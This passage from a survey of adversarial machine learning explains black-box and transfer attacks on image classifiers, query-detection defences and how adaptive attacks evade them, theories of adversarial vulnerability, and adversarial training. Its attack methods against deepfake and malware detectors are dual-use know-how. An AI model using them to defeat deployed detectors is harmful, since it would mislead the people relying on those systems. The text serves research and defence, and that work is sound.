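Square Attack can outperform attacks with full access when a network's gradients mislead their search. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against L∞ changes, but with an L2 limit of 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Salvatore and colleagues used, includes Square Attack for this reason.

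### Walking along the decision boundary

When the target returns only a label, neither method works without modification. Most small changes to a correctly labelled image don't change its label, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an input that the model already labels differently from the original image. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from a photograph of the target category. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the original, then a small step towards it. It keeps the new image if the model still gives a wrong label, and otherwise returns to the previous one. The image moves along the decision boundary and looks more and more like the original. In one example, a photograph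 of a Dalmatian had turned into a recognisable cat after about 10,000 queries, and the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

Boundary Attack's final perturbations on ResNet-50 were about as small as those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. It needed about 1.2 million queries to make them that small, though far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see. Brendel and colleagues also tried it on two models from the company Clarifai, one for recognizing brands and one for recognizing celebrities. These were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the adversarial images had slightly noticeable noise.

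Boundary Attack makes little use of the steps it rejects. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them to estimate a gradient. It first finds the boundary by binary search between a misclassified image and the original, checking the label at the midpoint and halving the gap each time. It then adds many tiny random changes u to the image at the boundary, recording φ = +1 if the label stays wrong and φ = −1 if it becomes correct. The average of φ·u points roughly along the gradient, into the region of wrong labels. This is the earlier slope estimate with only the sign of each answer, and it works only near the boundary because elsewhere every sign is the same. The attack moves in that direction, then searches back towards the original.

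Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack on ImageNet. After 1,000 queries per image, in the typical untargeted case, HopSkipJump had changed each colour value by about 6 brightness levels on average and Boundary Attack by about 24. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's average change was less than one level for any wrong label, but about 7 for a chosen label.

Ilyas and colleagues used a different method for target models that return only a label. They added random noise to an image many times and used the share of trials in which the model still returned the target label as a score, so each score took many queries. The table compares ImageNet results from three of the studies.

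| Study | Target returns | Goal | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 (average) | 99.7% to 100% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
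| Chen and colleagues | Top label only | Any wrong label | 1,000 (fixed) | About 50% |

The budget was 0.05 in the first four rows and slightly larger, at 16 brightness levels, in the last. The two label-only tests used only 100 images each, but the effect of withholding scores is still clear. For the same goal and budget, Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries without scores.

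### Training or choosing a surrogate

An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate and reuse it for any number of images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, an early test on commercial services. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, sent them to the target, and trained their own network on the labels it returned. They then shifted each digit slightly in the direction in which their network's output changed fastest, had the target label the new images, and trained again. Six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400. Finally, they used FGSM on their network to make adversarial digits and sent them to the target.

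The target, hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 78.72% of these digits, and 84.24% when the researchers started from 150 MNIST digits instead of their own drawings. With only 800 queries, they also misled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. The surrogate trained from the drawn digits recognised just 67% of ordinary test digits, so an inaccurate surrogate can still produce inputs that mislead the target.

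These figures show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the target's architecture or parameters. They have often been cited as evidence that commercial AI is easy to fool, but they are limited evidence for that claim because Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers that each service had trained for their own account, on MNIST digits they had uploaded. They also used a budget of 0.3, at which FGSM with full access defeats almost any undefended digit classifier.

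The method has not worked well on harder tasks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") and concluded that surrogates trained this way fail for complex image classification. Later experiments usually rely on a ready-made public model instead.

### Why some perturbations transfer

A perturbation made on one network exploits some weaknesses that other networks share and some that only that network has. The more closely the search follows the surrogate's gradient, the more it may rely on weaknesses specific to the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other networks, including ViT, a vision transformer with a very different architecture. The table gives the share of images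 that each network misclassified.

| Method | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| The same with variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Taking many steps doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on all the other models. Momentum adds part of the previous gradients to each new one, so the search doesn't follow every small change in the surrogate's loss. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using the gradients at random points nearby. A later method called GRA reached success rates of 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT.

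Random image transformations serve the same purpose. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on randomly resized, shifted or rotated copies of the image. A perturbation that works on all of them can't depend on exactly how the surrogate treats one arrangement of pixels. Attacking a group of surrogates together, called an ensemble, also makes the perturbation less dependent on any one model. The attacker follows the average gradient, in which directions that help against only one surrogate partly cancel out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that the success rate kept rising as they added surrogates, and exceeded 90% even on proprietary models such as GPT-4o.

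Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. They have to push the image into the region for a particular label, such as "ostrich", and that region may lie elsewhere in another network. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the correct category, which almost any direction will do. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that the momentum method achieves up to 87.9% success for untargeted transfer and about 20% at best for targeted transfer. The paper's own attack combines surrogates with queries, using the target model's responses to adjust the weights of 20 surrogates. It produced the chosen label after an average of three queries.

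Part of the gap comes from stopping attacks too early. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks well beyond the usual 40 steps, and one method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The surrogates gave the chosen label almost from the start, so an attacker who checked only them would have stopped long before the attack worked on the target.

### When transfer succeeds and when it fails

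The largest recent test of what affects transfer used deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They used each detector to perturb 2,000 manipulated images, with a budget of 8/255, and tested the results on all the others.

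On average, transfer was weak. Perturbations made with AutoAttack got manipulated images past another detector 7.21% of the time. Those made with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that uses random transformations succeeded 19.52% of the time, though the two attacks also differ in other ways. When the two detectors shared an architecture, AutoAttack's success rate rose by about 22 percentage points. The other attack gained most from shared pretraining (21 points) and shared training data (19 points).

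The average understates how vulnerable the detectors were. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any of its perturbed versions worked, excluding surrogates with the target's architecture or its full training data. By that measure, the success rate was 64.48%. An attacker can't know in advance which version will work, but each image had only 60 to 80 candidates, few enough to try if the target accepts queries.

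Transfer also depends on how the surrogate was trained and what the attack changes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better, even between different architectures, so anyone who publishes a hardened model also gives attackers a better surrogate. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to an image's pixels transferred between classifiers but changes to a network's internal values hardly did, probably because networks receive the same pixels but represent them differently internally. A larger budget made the internal attacks stronger on the surrogate without improving transfer.

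Transfer also depends on the attack. In tests on systems that look for intrusions in network traffic, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) measured median success rates of 82% to 88% for three methods, including FGSM and PGD. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 47%.

### Pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks

Many published success rates for "black-box" attacks come from experiments in which the attacker knows more than the term implies. In the most common setting in the review by Suya and colleagues, the attacker has surrogate models trained on the same data as the target, or on very similar data. Someone attacking a company's private model is more likely to have plenty of loosely related images from the internet, and the reviewers found no attack designed for that case. They also cite evidence that success falls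 sharply when the surrogate's training data doesn't overlap with the target's. A paper that doesn't describe its surrogates' training data therefore omits one of the main reasons its attack worked.

Unstated assumptions about what the attacker has also distort comparisons between attacks. One method used four surrogates and needed 1,242 queries on average. Its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which needed 2,317 but used no surrogates. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, trying transferred images first and running the search only on those that failed, it needed 117 queries on average.

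Query limits also need scrutiny because they vary widely between studies. Ilyas and colleagues allowed their attack with full scores up to a million queries per image, while Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time and attacks with full scores almost always succeeded. Most real services return more than a label but less than full scores, giving scores for a few top labels, yet Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for that setting. Average query counts can also mislead. Those for Square Attack, for example, cover only the images on which it succeeded.

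Stopping an attack after a fixed number of steps can make it look weaker than it is, since extra steps on a surrogate take little computation. Averaging over surrogates has the same effect, as the deepfake results show. Easy tests, however, make nearly every attack look perfect. When Suya and colleagues halved the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255, the success rates of some transfer attacks fell from close to 100% to below 60%.

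### Limiting what queries reveal

A defender can make queries slower, less informative or riskier for an attacker. None of this stops an attacker who needs no queries.

Rate limits are the simplest measure, but ordinary ones allow many queries. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about half a minute, and the targeted attack with full scores, which needs 11,550, takes under seven minutes. Only the label-only version would be seriously slowed, because its 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours per image. Charging for queries works similarly. Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one service in 2018, at which the two targeted attacks would cost about $28 and $6,500 per image. A limit strict enough to stop the attacks that need fewer queries would also block customers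 with many images to process, and an attacker can spread queries over several accounts.

Returning only a label means an attacker needs more queries, as the table of query counts shows, but HopSkipJump has made this less of an obstacle for untargeted attacks. Withholding the score also affects honest users, who may need it to decide when a person should check the result.

The third measure detects query attacks by the many nearly identical images they send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing an embedding of each query and cancelling an account whose queries lie too close together. The operator keeps the embedding model secret, so an attacker can test it only by having accounts cancelled. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised this design for clearing its history after each detection, which let an attacker with several accounts continue. Blacklight instead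 compares short fingerprints of the images across all accounts and rejects close matches. In some tests it cut the success rate of leading query attacks to 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

Such systems have to store and search past queries, and they can penalise innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical for hours. Loosening the detection threshold would avoid penalising the camera's owner but make attacks harder to detect. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes adaptive attacks that adjust the size and direction of their steps to keep each query just different enough from the last. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023)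 examined four of these defences and concluded that they were not yet secure.

Similarity is also a poor signal for some kinds of input. *MalProtect* (2023) found that a query attack on malware detectors evaded earlier similarity-based defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, compared with an average of just over 70% without one. The paper's own defence, which uses other signs of an attack as well as similarity, kept evasion to about 18% at most.

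## Theories of why adversarial inputs exist

Attackers can make adversarial inputs for almost any ordinary image classifier, but researchers still disagreed about why these inputs exist as of March 2026, according to Salvatore and colleagues. The answer matters for defence. If adversarial inputs exploit flaws in training, such as overfitting (learning quirks specific to the training examples), better training should remove them. If they exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see, a model could be very accurate and still be easy to mislead.

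### Excessive linearity

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that adversarial inputs exist because deep networks are too linear, whereas researchers had earlier attributed them to overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. Engineers build deep networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. In a linear model with thousands of inputs, many tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output, as in the earlier example with 3,072 brightness values. The main evidence is that FGSM, which treats a network as if it were linear, works well.

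This view may also explain why different models make the same mistakes. If every network roughly resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce, an image that misleads one should push the others towards the same wrong label. Goodfellow's group checked this by making adversarial digits on a deep network and testing them on two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. When the deep network and the linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when the deep network and the RBF network were both wrong. The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits made with FGSM, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

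Averaging several models did little to help, so the weakness is not specific to one training run. An attack on a group of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though, because PGD often lowers accuracy much more than FGSM within the same perturbation budget. If networks were linear over that distance, the two attacks would do equally well.

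*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the basic assumption of the linear explanation more directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The study found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the assumption, which goes a little too far, because a path can cross many regions where the network has similar slopes, and the network can then still behave almost linearly overall. A larger gap in the linear explanation is that it shows how small changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that allow this.

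### High-dimensional geometry

Another explanation is that even a very good classifier makes some errors, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every point. Mathematicians call the underlying effect concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever way one draws it. A cap around the pole that covers just 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so it comes close to most points on the sphere.

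Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with an artificial task. They trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they came from, in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

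Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. With 99% accuracy and 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were all close to this limit.

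High dimension alone does not make errors unavoidable, even on the spheres. A simpler network suited to the task learned to separate them perfectly with unlimited training data. With only a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random samples, but adversarial inputs existed.

The result is hard to apply to real images, which don't spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues found evidence against extending it directly. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary trained network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robustness than that network had.

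Recent work partially supports the geometric explanation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that higher input dimension makes adversarial inputs easier to find, and extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical cases by itself.

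### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the attacker's perturbation often contains real information about the target category, whereas both explanations so far treat it as meaningless. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, where x is an image and y is its label. This means that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image, and "non-robust", or fragile, if it does not.

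Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. If the network relies on the texture, an attacker can mislead it by changing the texture and leaving the ears intact.

The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain anything that helps to classify ordinary images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
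2. Assign each training image a new label. In one version the label is random, and in the other every category moves to the next, so that all dogs become frogs.
3. Perturb each image slightly until the classifier gives it the new label. To a person, the dog still looks like a dog, and its label, "frog", looks like a mistake.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their true labels.

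If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than guessing, or 10%. It scored 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. The shifted version is the harder test because the visible features point to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from ears and tails would misclassify ordinary dogs as frogs. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad categories, the scores with random and shifted labels were 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

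In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until its internal values in an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures without adversarial training.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
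|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, filtered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images made the network much more robust under ordinary training, so the data must be part of the cause. The gap between the last two rows shows that filtering recovered only part of the benefit.

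The explanation also accounts for transfer, since the same perturbations should mislead networks that learn the same fragile features. Among five architectures, those that learned most from the shifted-label images were also the most vulnerable to perturbations transferred from the original network.

### Replies to the feature experiments

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. The replies discuss how to interpret the results.

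Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations also contained traces of robust features. A linear model restricted to provably robust features, trained on the random-label images, correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Part of the 63.3% accuracy can therefore be explained without fragile features. Trained on the shifted-label images, the same model scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% accuracy is much better evidence that fragile features help classify ordinary images.

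*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on those images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace argued that the labels carry information about what the first network learned, and that the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues works the same way. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this information would help on ordinary images only if the first network's features were useful there.

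A further experiment supports their reply. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that misled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, kept giving the correct label. These perturbations produced the chosen label 98.6% of the time on the attacked network but only 0.8% on a newly trained one. For ordinary PGD, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment, the new network classified 23.7% of ordinary images correctly after training on PGD images, but only 2.5% after training on images with Nakkiran's perturbations. The first network's labels were equally consistent in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. PGD perturbations contain something other networks can use that Nakkiran's lack.

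The same result shows that some adversarial inputs are just flaws in one network. Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every brightness value. But 10% of the training labels were wrong. A network trained until it fitted almost all the labels, including wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early avoided the problem.

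Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results and said they had never claimed that features were the only cause. Their narrower claim, which the experiments support well, is that fixing flaws in models will not be enough, because fragile features would remain.

It is less clear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns peculiar to a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones for learning good representations of images. The 2019 experiments measured how well fragile features predict labels on one dataset, which is a weaker kind of usefulness.

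### Accuracy and robustness

If fragile features help a classifier, it should lose some accuracy when it stops using them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy exists in a simple setting, where a classifier can use one strongly predictive feature or many weakly predictive ones.

Suppose the strong clue gives the correct label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to change. There are also 10,000 weak clues, each with an average value of +0.03 for one category and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. One weak clue barely helps to predict the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak clue by 0.06 can reverse that average and make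 a classifier that relies on it wrong about 99.9% of the time. The designer can therefore use the strong clue alone and get 95% accuracy with or without an attack, or use the weak clues and get 99.9% accuracy without an attack but almost zero under one.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that real networks face a similar choice, and that robust networks learn features closer to those people use, but their proof covers only data with this structure. Ilyas and colleagues describe very similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one, so the trade-off there comes from the training method.

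Real photographs may be more like that second case. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images of different categories in four datasets were much farther apart than the usual perturbation budget. In principle, then, some classifier could label every image correctly and keep that label under any perturbation within the budget. But training may not find such a classifier, especially with limited data. Ilyas and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input dimension.

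Hardening a network has also improved its accuracy in some cases. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training lowered one MNIST network's error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

On harder datasets, robust classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models on each of its benchmarks were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on such images than the median ordinary model. The gap has narrowed over the years but is still at least 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. In October, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still described the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle. Current methods clearly reduce accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable for natural images.

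### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues also take a geometric approach, but they study the images a network assigns to a category instead of those it gets wrong. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all possible inputs the network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. The "cat" manifold includes photographs of cats and any pattern of noise that the network confidently labels "cat".

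One hypothesis is that the set of inputs a model confidently assigns to a class extends in far too many directions. A thin sheet leaves most of a room empty, but a shape that extends in nearly every available direction can come close to every point. If the images a model confidently labels "cat" nearly fill the space of possible images, any photograph of a dog will be close to one of them.

To collect samples, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

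(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions (formally, an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). The ratio counts these directions but gives less weight to those with little variation. With three directions and variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2, and with 1, 0 and 0 it is 1.

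The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy was 0%, and about 10 for natural images of one category. A second method, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's manifolds had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of gibberish.

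#### A toy model of distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6 on average. The second covers the directions in which it does extend, and is zero when the ellipsoid is large enough to reach the point in those directions.

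With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. The paper gives about 50 for an ellipsoid of full dimension, although its formula and stated radii (evenly spread between 6 and 30) give about 11. Either way, the distance falls sharply. Even 11 is larger than attacks usually allow, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model therefore explains the trend but not why such small perturbations succeed.

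#### The test on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from random images. Both patterns appeared in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. Squared distances from random noise ranged from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

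Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the ratio of 10 for natural images. Most samples from their manifolds still looked like noise. But one network with 71% robust accuracy produced some samples, from its lowest-dimensional categories, that were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

These network results are correlations. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension of its manifolds, and adversarial training might reduce dimension and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. The causal link from dimension to distance is established only in the toy model, where the researchers could vary dimension directly.

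The sampling method also produces part of the correlation. A fragile network needs only a tiny change to random noise before it classifies the image as a cat with high confidence, so the search stops close to where it began. The samples are then nearly pure noise, which varies equally in every direction and has a participation ratio close to 3,072. A high measured dimension may therefore be partly a result of fragility rather than its cause. It is still striking that the network classifies so much noise as cats, but the measurement doesn't independently confirm the explanation.

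### Experiments on people

Salvatore and colleagues contrast networks with people, whom these perturbations do not fool. Two experiments found that the perturbations can influence people slightly.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used a group of networks to make perturbations, then showed people the perturbed images for less than a tenth of a second and had them choose quickly between two categories. The perturbations made people more likely to choose the category the attack was aimed at, even when the picture belonged to neither. Turning the perturbations upside down weakened this effect, so the results weren't just due to noise making the pictures harder to see. The attack did not deceive people as reliably as it deceives networks.

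Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the picture showed something else. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no brightness value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. The effect is very weak, and choosing the more catlike of two vases is quite different from mistaking a vase for a cat, as a network might. But the results suggest that some patterns in these perturbations are meaningful to people too, as one would expect if fragile features are partly made of familiar ones.

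### Which explanations can be true together

Linearity and fragile features are compatible explanations because they explain different things. In the example with 10,000 weak clues, training gives the clues weight because they do predict the label, and small changes to all of them reverse the result because the classifier adds them up linearly. Useful features and accidental flaws can also coexist in one network, as Nakkiran's perturbations show. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

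The explanations imply different ways to make a model more robust. If excessive linearity were the main cause, less linear classifiers should resist attack better, but Ilyas and colleagues report that they don't. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, a network can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. Hardened image classifiers are far more robust than undefended ones even though they usually make more ordinary errors, so that limit can't explain why today's undefended networks are fragile. The network trained on the shifted-label images learned something useful about ordinary images, which it should not have done if overfitting were the only cause.

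The perceptual-manifold explanation is harder to distinguish from the fragile-features explanation. A network that stops relying on fragile features will probably also accept less noise, so both explanations predict the pattern in the 18 networks. Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone would not explain why the whole manifold shrinks, but they did not test the two explanations against each other. One test would be to train networks directly for lower-dimensional manifolds, then check whether they become more robust and whether they still learn from the relabelled images.

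## Experiments on defended models

The most widely studied defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which the training software attacks the model as it learns and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues framed this as a min-max problem, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

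Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and the average is over the training images x with their correct labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images.

### One training step

The software approximates the inner maximisation with projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common recipe. Leaving out refinements, one step goes like this:

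1. Take a batch of one or two thousand training images.
2. Start from a random point within 8/255 of each image and take ten PGD steps of 2/255 against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss of the altered images on their correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the altered images. The next batch needs new ones, because the network has changed.

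The earlier three-pixel classifier shows the effect of training on an attacked image. Its score was 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.9, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 could lower the dog's score from 0.1 to −0.02, which changed the label to "ostrich". Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), a standard choice, and each training step moves the parameters by 0.1 times the gradient. After one step on the attacked image, the score becomes 4.025x₁ − 5.979x₂ + 2.035x₃ − 0.850, and the unaltered dog scores about 0.20. The attacker's best perturbation still lowers the score by 0.12, but only to about 0.075, so the label stays "dog".

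A real network has to do this for every image at once, which is much harder, and the inner attack takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step adversarial iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Where the leaderboard stands

Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network from 2017 is the usual baseline for measuring progress. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard that tests such networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table combines figures from the current leaderboard with figures from an early version, dating from about the end of 2020. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm.

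| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader in 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, nearly all synthetic, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They estimate that training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is a lot of computation for sorting tiny images into ten categories. The network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack.

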